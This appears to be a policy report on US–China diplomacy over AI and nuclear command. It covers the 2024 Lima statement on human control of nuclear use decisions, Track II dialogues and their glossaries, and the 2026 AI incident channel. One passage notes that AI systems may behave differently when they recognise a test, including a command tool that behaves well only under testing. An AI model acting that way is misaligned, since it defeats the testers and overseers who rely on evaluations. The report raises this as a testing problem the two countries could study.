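Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made this statement before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Because Xi commands the PLA, his agreement carries more authority than anything the diplomats in Geneva could have offered. But the statement is only one sentence long and does not cover many of the ways AI could affect a nuclear decision.

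### The wording in English and Chinese

The White House published two sentences relevant to military AI. In one, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the other, they stressed the need to weigh the risks carefully and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner".

China's foreign ministry published its own account in English the next day, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). It uses the same words on nuclear weapons as the American account, and its second sentence differs only slightly.

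Xinhua, the state news agency, published shorter accounts. The nuclear clause in its Chinese-language readout, written by Han and Yang in Lima, is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which roughly means that people should continue to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The verb 维持 (maintain) implies that they already do. Xinhua also issued an English readout, which China's Ministry of Commerce reposted as *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), and a two-paragraph item on AI, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

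| Account | AI risks and safety | Human control of the nuclear decision | Prudent development of military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Included | Included | Included |
| Chinese foreign ministry, in English | Included | Included | Included |
| Xinhua readout, in Chinese | Omitted | Included | Omitted |
| Xinhua readout, in English | Omitted | Included | Omitted |
| Xinhua item on AI, in English | Omitted | Included, with the added words "instead of AI" | Omitted |

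Xinhua's readouts in both languages omitted the second sentence, the one that applies to drones, command software and everything else the two militaries might test. Xinhua may have cut it for length, and the foreign ministry's account shows that China did not disown it, but a PLA officer who saw only the Chinese readout would not have known that Xi had agreed to anything about military AI beyond nuclear weapons.

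The second sentence also resembles Chinese policy more than American policy. Chinese diplomats have long called for prudence and responsibility in military AI, although Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China often resists the word "responsible" as politically charged. The word was evidently acceptable to China in a phrase of its own. The nuclear sentence was an American idea, so the two sentences may have been a trade, although neither government has described them that way.

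### From Woodside to Lima

The United States had already adopted a broader rule for itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use, as quoted by Lawfare. Jake Sullivan later announced that the United States would seek a global accord barring AI from authorizing a nuclear strike without a human in the decision loop, Deccan Herald reported.

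Hopes for a Chinese commitment rose just before the Woodside summit of November 2023. In *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, Patrick, Magnier and Wang cited two sources who expected the presidents to ban AI from the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. Specialists interviewed by Breaking Defense were more cautious because neither country had shown signs of accepting a binding limit. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, nevertheless called human control of nuclear weapons "the lowest-hanging fruit". The presidents did not make such a pledge at the summit.

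Lawfare suggested several reasons for China's hesitation. The two governments had hardly discussed military AI. The United States had already made the promise on its own, so it offered nothing new in return. Chinese officials may also have valued the idea less because an adversary had proposed it, a bias that psychologists call reactive devaluation. Other countries were also hesitant. Bonnie Jenkins explained that the United States had dropped the nuclear clause from its declaration on military AI so that it would not become a "stumbling block" for states that might endorse the rest.

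The presidents left the subject to Sullivan and Wang Yi. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reports that the Geneva talks are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions, so the progress was probably made privately between Sullivan and Wang. It was slow, and GZERO Media reported that the White House had disclosed by September 2024 that China was refusing to commit.

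Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had moved. Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, replied only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and that there was one now. After leaving office, Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. In his view, the Chinese are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so by agreeing, China would be seen to differ from its partner.

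Sullivan negotiated the statement and has an interest in presenting it as hard-won. No Chinese negotiator appears to have published an account to compare with his. Press reports in 2023 described an American attempt to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems, which include sensors, communications and launch equipment. The sentence agreed in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If those reports were accurate, the United States seems to have secured the agreement partly by narrowing its request.

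### What the sentence covers and leaves out

A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons depends on sensors, analysts, advisers and communications links, and AI could assist all of them. The table compares the American policy of 2022 with the Lima statement at each step.

| Step | What AI might do | US policy of 2022 | Lima statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Search satellite and radar data for signs of an attack | A person in the loop for critical actions | Not covered |
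| Advice | Judge an enemy's intentions, rank targets or recommend a response | A person in the loop for critical actions | Not covered |
| Decision | Order a nuclear strike | A person in the loop | Human control |
| Execution | Pass on the order and launch the weapons | A person in the loop for critical actions | Probably not covered |
| Conventional attack on an enemy's nuclear command | Find bunkers, radars or satellites to strike | Not covered | Not covered |

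The statement also does not specify who must decide, or when. In peacetime, a leader might approve a rule that missiles launch automatically if an enemy destroys the capital. A person would have made that decision, but perhaps years before the crisis and without knowing anything about it.

Early warning is probably the most serious gap. Suppose that, during a crisis over Taiwan, a satellite picks up sunlight reflected from high cloud, and Chinese software reports that an American submarine has fired nuclear missiles at China. In trials, the software detected 99% of attacks and gave a false alarm on only one night in 10,000. With ten minutes to decide, the Chinese leader mistakes the 99% detection rate for the chance that the attack is real and orders retaliation.

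He has misunderstood the figure, because the chance that an alarm is real also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000. Over a million nights, the software would detect about ten real attacks and raise about a hundred false alarms, so about one alarm in eleven would be real.

The leader has honoured the plain wording of the Lima statement, because he controlled the decision and no machine gave the order. But a machine supplied the one fact on which his decision depended. China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first would not have stopped him either, since he believed the Americans had already fired. He may also have less time to decide in future. Dawn cited a Pentagon forecast that China would probably keep much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030.

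Chinese specialists know about this problem. Qi Haotian, in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), writes that the difficulty goes beyond "controlling the button" because militaries use AI at many points in systems that combine people and machines. He warns that in a tense moment leaders may rely too heavily on AI advice, even if the algorithm is biased, the training data are flawed or an enemy has tampered with the inputs.

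The broader American wording would help only slightly. It would involve an officer at the warning stage, but if the software had been right in every exercise, she might confirm the alarm within seconds. The leader would have benefited more from a second sensor of a different type, a display showing how often alarms turn out to be false, and tests that included glare from clouds. All three are matters of TEVV, on which the presidents reached no agreement.

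Conventional attacks on nuclear forces may worry Beijing even more. Qi argues that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear weapons, which might tempt the weaker side to use them before it lost them. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads, while the United States had 1,770 deployed. Washington could comply fully with the Lima statement, whose narrow wording suits both countries, and still use AI to hunt for Chinese missile launchers.

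The presidents also did not agree on any way to check compliance. An inspector who saw a human operator at a console would learn little about how much the operator relied on software.

Some accounts make the statement sound broader than it is. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites it as evidence of growing agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorizing or executing a launch, but the agreed sentence does not mention execution. Camp and Bachman describe it as a promise to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, which the sentence does not mention either.

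### Why China agreed in Lima after refusing in Seoul

China gave up very little by agreeing to the statement. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that a US Defense Intelligence Agency report published the month before did not mention AI in its discussion of China's nuclear forces.

The statement also suits the Communist Party's tight control of the army, since Xi has no obvious wish to delegate a nuclear launch to anyone, human or machine. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so it has less need for a machine that can launch instantly. The statement also did not require Beijing to admit inspectors or explain its procedures.

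These reasons help explain why China could accept the statement, but not why it did so in Lima. They applied equally at Woodside, which was also a meeting of the two presidents. By Lima, however, the two sides had talked privately for a year and had probably arrived at narrower wording. Biden was also about to leave office. China's account of the meeting emphasizes a smooth transition to the next administration, and a shared statement on nuclear weapons was an easy way to show that relations were stable.

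China's refusal in Seoul two months earlier was narrower than the rejection of the basic principle suggested by news reports such as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The Seoul clause extended to early warning and launch, and it repeated almost word for word a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made together. Accepting it would have meant adopting a formula written by three other nuclear powers, as part of a longer document on military AI that China did not want. The Lima statement required China to accept only one sentence, which its own officials had helped to negotiate and which Xi could announce as an equal.

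The Seoul and Lima occasions differed in too many ways to say for certain why China agreed to a text only in Lima. The wording is a strong candidate, because a year later China apparently also declined to vote for a UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems, which had a different sponsor. However, the broader Seoul and UN texts both came from large gatherings, while the narrower Lima statement came from a private negotiation. China may prefer to settle nuclear questions with Washington directly. Russia seems less important, because China agreed in Lima even though this opened a gap with Moscow, just as endorsing the Seoul text would have.

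Offering China the unchanged Lima sentence in a multilateral forum would be a good way to distinguish between these explanations. A refusal would suggest that the forum was the main obstacle, while agreement would suggest that the extra wording in Seoul mattered more.

### Proposals to extend the statement

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua CISS, has proposed something close to that. He writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that the Lima statement drew a clear red line. He wants China and the United States to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and to promote it jointly at the UN. He thinks Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president creates an opportunity to do this.

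A November 2025 Breaking Defense article by three CNAS researchers made a similar suggestion and added that Trump and Xi should tell their governments to work out implementation and verification. Britain and France should be easy to persuade, since they have already promised more, but Russia would be difficult.

Sun would also apply the principle to other strategic systems with a strong deterrent effect. He does not name any, and suggests that unofficial experts begin by defining them. If the definition included missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, for example, a promise about nuclear decisions would also limit how both countries fight a conventional war.

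His proposal for deepening the agreement is the most useful for safety work. He suggests dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, identifying the risks at each one, and finding red lines that both sides can accept. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and thinks the two countries should also consider AI's benefits. For early warning, his method might produce a rule that no AI-generated alarm reaches a leader until a different kind of sensor has confirmed it. Each government could adopt such a rule without showing the other its software.

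Yet Sun does not want the two militaries to start on this soon. He writes that on military matters they should promote and deepen the principles they already share, rather than rush into "substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". He thinks nuclear forces are too sensitive and mutual openness will be hard to achieve in the near term. It isn't clear who would carry out his detailed risk assessments. Scholars and retired officers could begin them, but only people with access to the systems could judge whether the scenarios are realistic.

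### Whether the statement changed anything

The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024), published five days after the meeting, pointed out that the statement was not binding and that nothing guaranteed a formal agreement would follow. Sullivan told reporters that he had no assurance the incoming Trump administration would carry it out.

The sceptics have so far been right about the Lima statement's practical effects. Neither country is known to have changed a weapon, a procedure or a test because of it, and no formal agreement has followed. This is unsurprising, since both countries promised only to keep doing what they already did. Sullivan argued that the two governments had to start somewhere and could build from a basic principle. That is a fair defence of a first step, but it gets weaker with each year that the two governments go no further.

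The statement had some diplomatic value, and the sceptics are less convincing if they mean to deny this. Before Lima, China had told the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control but, according to experts cited by GZERO Media, had avoided direct official statements about AI and nuclear launch. Now that its president has made one, it would be awkward for a Chinese delegate to argue in public that the subject is off limits. The statement would not stop China from automating a launch system in secret.

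Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have directly invoked the Lima statement in 2025 or 2026. Since Biden left office, mostly scholars and former officials have cited it. Trump has little reason to credit a predecessor's agreement. China's silence is harder to explain, since the statement is one of the few American-backed texts on military AI that it has accepted.

In September 2026, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey urged Trump to obtain a commitment from Xi that people would stay in control of nuclear launch decisions, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Xi had made nearly the same commitment to Biden less than two years earlier. The lawmakers may have wanted him to renew it with a new president, which would be sensible, because no institution maintains a statement between two leaders after one of them leaves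 office.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding between Trump and Xi covering all military decisions that use AI. The Lima sentence is much narrower but better documented. An American official could start from it when raising early warning with a Chinese counterpart, without arguing over translation, because both governments published the same English words.

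## Unofficial dialogues and the exchanges their Chinese members propose

Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Its Chinese and American experts agreed, at least seven months before Xi and Biden did, that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese members have also proposed more specific exchanges on military AI than Chinese officials have in public, including advance notice of deployments and a military hotline. The strength of these proposals as evidence of Chinese receptivity depends on how close the members who made them are to the PLA and the government.

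### How the dialogue works

According to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS, speaking in Brookings' webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Brookings suggested the dialogue to a former Chinese vice foreign minister in July 2019, after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum. The two teams first met that October and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. They meet in neutral countries, but met online during the pandemic. Two non-profits, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

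The teams published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, thinks the privacy built trust. The teams also exchanged memos before the early rounds, and he found those on how AI fails the most useful. A military that thinks its rival doesn't understand these failures can assume the rival will soon field unsafe systems, which gives it an excuse to rush. The memos gave both teams evidence against that assumption, but they could only show what Chinese experts knew, not what the PLA did about it.

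The teams have also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, who designed many of them, started with simple hypothetical cases and moved on to games in which Chinese and American players were on the same team. She wrote the accidents so that nobody could tell which country had caused them. The subjects included accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons and AI in nuclear decisions. Sometimes the Chinese team wrote the scenario, and Schneider found that the differences between the two teams' scenarios showed what each side feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese player, recalled that almost everyone wanted to keep a person in the loop.

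Experts are therefore already engaged in two of the lighter forms of cooperation, work on vocabulary and joint exercises. Politics has made this work harder but has not stopped it. Xiao said meetings became more difficult whenever Washington announced more sanctions.

### Who takes part on the Chinese side

Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (April 2024) lists the CISS team. Most of the 17 people named are civilian academics, in fields from international relations to human-computer interaction. Two, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, are retired senior colonels who worked at the PLA's National Defense University. CISS also included a critic of the American approach, Zhu Rongsheng, who had complained in print a year earlier that American "soft rules" shut China out. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer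 not to be identified". They might be serving officers or officials, or people who dislike publicity.

The group that wrote the Chinese glossary has a clearer link to the PLA. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists 14 members, including the two retired colonels and two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin. Zhu directs the university's institute for defence technology and strategic studies, and Xie is in its department of intelligent science and technology.

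Two professors at a PLA university would almost certainly have needed permission to put their names to a document written for an American audience. They may not have met the Americans, since neither is on the April list and Xiao said in the webinar that some of the 20 to 30 experts in the Chinese pool contribute without attending.

CISS assembled this group itself. In its published descriptions of the group, CISS doesn't say whether any ministry approves the members or receives a report after each round. But according to the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, national ministries commission research from the centre, which gives it a route to the government. The collection's examples include the ministries for foreign affairs, science and finance, but not defence. If CISS does report to the government on the dialogue, its reports probably reach diplomats more easily than the people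 who test weapons.

### Two glossaries instead of one

The glossary began as a joint project. CISS had suggested 64 terms and Brookings 42, and 25 terms appeared on both lists. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023) describes a plan to settle principles for a joint text and publish it. In August 2024 the teams published two parallel glossaries instead. Brookings presents this as a choice to compare definitions rather than look for the lowest common denominator. That is reasonable, though it also meant the teams did not have to agree on definitions. Xiao said that the five recognized nuclear powers had taken ten years to produce their own glossary.

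| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. | No single definition. The entry repeats China's 2022 working paper, which would ban "unacceptable" weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. |
| Meaningful human control | Operators decide consciously and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. Designers have tested the weapon and trainers have prepared its users. | "Not an official military term." People confirm the weapon's actions at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before a strike. |
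| Transparency | The extent to which people who deal with an AI system can get information about it. | People can clearly understand how a system works and decides, but transparency must not harm national interests. |

The two definitions of meaningful human control would allow different weapons. Suppose a trained officer who knows the target area launches a thoroughly tested drone, which then attacks a radar without his further approval. A second drone has hardly been tested, but its operator confirms every target before it strikes. The first drone could satisfy the American definition but would fail the Chinese one, and the second would do the reverse. If both governments promised "meaningful human control" without agreeing on a definition, each could follow its own definition and still accuse the other of breaking the promise.

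The Chinese definition omits testing, the most important part for an exchange on TEVV. It is much stricter than China's proposed ban in requiring a person to confirm the target before each strike. A separate Chinese entry on controllability includes the power to suspend or terminate a system, a requirement that the two official papers of 2025 left out.

Another entry is harder to reconcile with human confirmation. Under "target confirmation", the Chinese authors have the AI system itself check that a target is lawful to attack. They may mean that a person checks after the machine does. An American team would do well to ask, because a tired operator who sees that the software has cleared a target may not check it carefully.

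The teams have since begun defining terms related to risk. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American glossary now has entries for loss of control and unintentional escalation. Neither glossary is official, so a government could reject any of these definitions without embarrassment.

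### Kahl's proposals and the Chinese replies

The dialogue's most useful document on exchanges is Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, from November 2025. Sisson asked how the two countries might decide which AI risks to address first. The countries could rank the risks by likely harm, by the number of ways a system could cause a crisis, or by how soon the system will be ready for use. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team, responded with a list of practical steps, and two Chinese members, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian, also responded.

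The table sets Kahl's main proposals beside the Chinese authors' replies. "Endorsed" means the Chinese author supported a similar idea. Sun and Xiao were responding to Sisson, not Kahl, so "passed over" doesn't mean they rejected the proposal.

| Kahl's proposal | Sun Chenghao | Xiao Qian |
|---|---|---|
| A shared taxonomy of failures and incidents | Endorsed: wants a detailed log that sorts errors by nature and impact. | Endorsed in general: calls a hierarchy of risks a constructive starting point. |
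| Exchange of TEVV principles and process documents, without code | Passed over | Conditional: would exchange safety principles and best practices in "low-sensitivity areas". |
| Notice of exercises with AI-enabled systems, and safety lessons afterwards | Endorsed and extended: wants notice of deployments and reports after operations. | Passed over |
| Standard procedures for communicating when a system has unintended effects | Endorsed: wants crisis channels with technical means of telling a malfunction from an attack. | Endorsed in general: official channels should stay open in a crisis. |
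| Human authorization for any use of weapons in routine encounters | Conditional: in lethal operations, people must approve or at least supervise the identification of targets. | Passed over |
| No use of AI to interfere with nuclear command systems | Passed over: wants red lines but doesn't list them. | Passed over, though Xiao praises the Lima statement. |
| Protection of crisis channels against AI-generated fakes | Passed over | Passed over |

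Sun's reply is the more detailed. His error log would record each time a system's decision differs greatly from what its designers expected, such as when a drone misidentifies a target or a missile defence system misses an incoming threat. Over time, engineers could use the log to distinguish faults in the model from faults caused by its surroundings. But Sun doesn't say who would keep the log or whether the other country could read it, and a log that China didn't share would help only the PLA's engineers.

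Sun also wants different rules for different uses. In nuclear command and in identifying targets for lethal attack, a person should either approve each decision or supervise the machine and be able to step in. Some reconnaissance and supply systems could gradually run without a person if they are reliable and people can trace afterwards what they did. He adds that a government must be able to demonstrate human control, not just claim it, because in many systems the person only gives formal approval. He doesn't mention TEVV by name, but a military would probably need evidence from tests to demonstrate such control.

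Sun's proposal to give notice of deployments goes further than Kahl's proposal to give notice of exercises. The PLA chooses when and where to hold an exercise, but a list of deployments would show the Americans which units have AI-enabled weapons and perhaps where they are. The PLA is unlikely to accept that soon. Sun therefore seems not to be merely repeating an official line, though as a scholar with no authority over deployments he risks little by proposing it. He also proposes joint crisis simulations, which the two teams had already tried among themselves.

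Xiao's reply starts from the security dilemma and is more cautious. Xiao accepts exchanges on safety principles, best practices and capacity-building, after both governments have identified the areas where cooperation isn't feasible. It is unclear whether Kahl's process documents would qualify. A general description of how engineers check software for faults might count as best practice, but a description of how the PLA tests a missile targeting system almost certainly wouldn't.

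Both scholars call for "red lines", but Sun means military uses of AI that both countries would give up, while Xiao means subjects that both would agree not to discuss. An American negotiator who heard only the phrase might think that both scholars were proposing a ban on certain military uses of AI.

### The proposals of 2026

Chinese members went a little further in the June 2026 collection. Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote that the two countries might share "testing and validation practices" in a limited and localized way, along with some information about algorithm safety. This is the closest any Chinese member has come in print to Kahl's exchange of TEVV documents, but Qi hedged the suggestion heavily with the words "perhaps even, in the future".

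He is more definite about incidents. He wants a channel used only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, whether it is spreading, and whether someone has faked it. The two sides would not use it to settle blame. He suggests a short template covering the time window, the sector affected, the sender's confidence about the cause, any signs of spoofing, and the steps taken to contain the problem.

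For a stray patrol boat, the message might say that one boat left its route between 02:10 and 02:25, probably because of a camera fault, that there is no sign of hacking, and that the other boats have been recalled to port. A duty officer could fill this in within minutes without admitting fault or explaining the software. This suits a system like China's, in which junior officers hesitate to improvise with foreigners, though they would still need orders allowing them to send the message.

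In the collection, Xiao supports joint discussion of AI evaluation and safety testing but does not say whether this should include weapons. Dong Ting of CISS partly addresses Kahl's concern about fakes. She suggests that the two governments take a few hours to check AI-generated content through their existing crisis channels before they respond to it politically.

In the same collection, Sun warns against rushing into military cooperation, which is in tension with his earlier call for notice of deployments. He may see notice as a distant goal and caution as advice for now, or he may have become more pessimistic. Either way, an American official who quotes the earlier call should know about the later warning.

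Exchanges on how to test AI systems that behave differently when they recognize a test might satisfy Xiao's condition and still help military testers. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested such exchanges at a Brookings event in October 2026. Companies in both countries can study this behavior in civilian models. But it is at least as dangerous in a military command tool that behaves well only when it detects a test, and engineers could compare ways to catch it without discussing any weapon.

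The dialogue's newest publication is Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Sisson wrote with Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in September 2026. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their proposals. Sisson argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of meaningful human control.

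Jiang endorsed a narrower version of the pledge on nuclear command that Sun and Xiao had left out. Kahl wanted no AI interference with nuclear command systems at all. Jiang's red line, as AsiaOne reports it, covers only attacks that AI launches autonomously, so a general could still order an attack that uses AI.

Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents because one country's defensive software might react automatically to suspicious activity on its network, and the other country might mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Like the existing defence telephone link, it would help only if China answered. AsiaOne noted that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

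### Other unofficial dialogues

Few other dialogues offer better evidence about the PLA. CISS also runs a dialogue between China and Europe with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Switzerland, but the June 2026 collection doesn't name its members or anything it has produced. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, CISS and the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) discussed confidence-building measures for military AI and ways to work together, according to UNIDIR (2026). The meeting produced no published proposal for the US and Chinese militaries.

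A dialogue on the digital economy has produced more written agreement. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the dialogue's eighth round, held in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry discussed AI, semiconductors and better communication between the governments, and agreed on a set of joint recommendations. The Brookings and CISS teams had not been able to agree on a shared glossary. The difference could have many causes, but it fits Xiao's view that exchange is easier on less sensitive subjects.

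PLA academics also meet Americans at large defence conferences such as the Shangri-La Dialogue, but officers there are more likely to state positions than to compare test procedures.

### Whether any idea has reached official talks

Members of the Brookings dialogue believe it has influenced policy. Kahl told the webinar that its participants were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed their principle on nuclear weapons. Qi writes more generally that unofficial dialogues have had "tangible policy impact". Both men have put years into this work, which may bias their assessments.

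The nuclear principle is the best case for the dialogues having influenced Beijing. Brookings reported the experts' agreement in April 2024, before the Chinese government had publicly endorsed the principle, and the dialogue may have made the idea more familiar in Beijing. But Sullivan was also pressing Wang Yi on the subject, and Xi could have agreed to the principle even if the scholars had never met.

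The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create is weaker evidence. It resembles the hotline Jiang proposed, but his paper came out only about two weeks before the summit, which is very late to influence it. Qi had published his version in June, and American researchers had made similar proposals, so nobody can trace the idea to one source. Jiang also asked for a line between the two militaries, and it isn't clear that the new channel reaches the PLA.

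Some of the dialogue's influence may be harder to see, because officials seldom say where they got an idea. David Edelman, an American member and former official, said on Brookings' podcast from Geneva that people in government have no time for 50-page studies of every question and rely on outsiders to scope out directions.

### Whether these scholars speak for the PLA

Ryan Hass, another American member, said he had met scepticism about Track II inside and outside government. For military AI, the sceptics have a good case. When a journalist asked the webinar's panel how the two militaries' approaches differed, Schneider replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. She added that the United States had published its policies on the use of AI in war, while the Americans were still waiting for similar public statements from China.

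The Chinese members who wrote these proposals are civilians using their own names, and Beijing can disown any of them. Edelman considers this deniability an advantage because it lets people test ideas safely. It also means that a proposal can circulate for years without anyone in the PLA considering it. A scholar's article does not signal approval from China's leaders. Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed in October 2026 that official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top in China".

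Qi's own essay supports the sceptics. He writes that the next step is to break through bureaucratic barriers and bring the experts' findings into military decision-making, which suggests that the PLA is not yet using them.

The dialogue has ties to the Chinese government and military, so sceptics would go too far in dismissing it as private talk. The government commissions research from CISS, retired PLA officers sit on its team, and two professors at a PLA university helped to write its glossary. The newsletter aisafetychina notes in its survey of Chinese experts that their views aren't official policy but do help to shape the debate at home. Beijing could also easily have stopped the meetings, but has let them continue for seven years.

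Members with PLA ties have taken part in the dialogues, but on the public evidence they have joined only in the least demanding form of cooperation, agreeing on definitions. Zhu Qichao, Xie Haibin and the two retired colonels put their names to those definitions. The proposals for notices, hotlines and shared testing practices came from Sun, Xiao, Qi and Jiang, none of whom is listed with a military post. The retired officers may have helped to shape those proposals in private.

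Brookings and CISS could use the method that produced the glossaries to find out whether they would go further. Each team would write an account, from public sources, of how its country's military tests a drone after a software update, and the teams would publish the two accounts side by side. The Americans could draw on what the Pentagon already releases. The Chinese team would need help from someone like Zhu or Xie, and the PLA would have to decide whether to allow it.

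## The Trump–Xi talks of 2026 and the AI incident channel

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, as members of the unofficial dialogues had proposed. They announced it after the second of three meetings that year between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. After the third, in November, the US treasury secretary described a much broader understanding about military AI, but no published Chinese text confirms it. Economic officials lead the talks, and there is no public sign that the PLA takes part.

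### From Beijing in May to New York in September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, two years after the only previous round, in Geneva. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that they had announced few details. Chow also wrote that concern about AI had risen in both countries since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with exceptional skill at cyberattacks. This may be why the later proposals dealt with advanced models rather than weapons.

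The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says that the presidents agreed in Beijing to build a "relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. The two governments apply the phrase to their whole relationship, a much looser use than in arms control, where strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. China's September text adds "respect" to fairness and reciprocity, a word its foreign ministry had used in 2024 when it made American respect for China's core interests a condition for resuming arms control talks.

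Specialists disagreed about what the summit meant for AI. Fudan University (2026) considered the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, while *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

One American argument for the talks could easily put Chinese officials off them. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue helps Washington learn where China is succeeding and failing with AI. Without it, she said, the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu no longer speaks for the government, but Chinese opponents of military transparency suspect Washington of wanting to find and exploit such vulnerabilities.

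US officials made the proposal on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Lonergan, they proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that chip export controls were not discussed and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. The Chinese account in China Daily described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on economic and trade issues, including AI.

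### The September texts

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the presidents had finished their summit without a formal agreement on AI. The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel that evening, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

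| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it. | The two sides agree on establishing it. |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
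| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology, so officials probably negotiated the wording together. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the officials counted the New York meeting as the first.

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese texts still use "AI", and Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a weaker statement from a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, who said that China respected the American choice of term and that the two sides could seek consensus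 as the technology develops.

The two names could cause confusion about what to report. Bessent has described the channel as covering incidents with each country's "SI models", which seems to mean the large general-purpose models that companies release. The camera software on an uncrewed patrol boat is AI by any ordinary definition, but an American official might not consider it an SI model. If the boat went astray, Beijing could expect a warning that Washington did not think it had to give.

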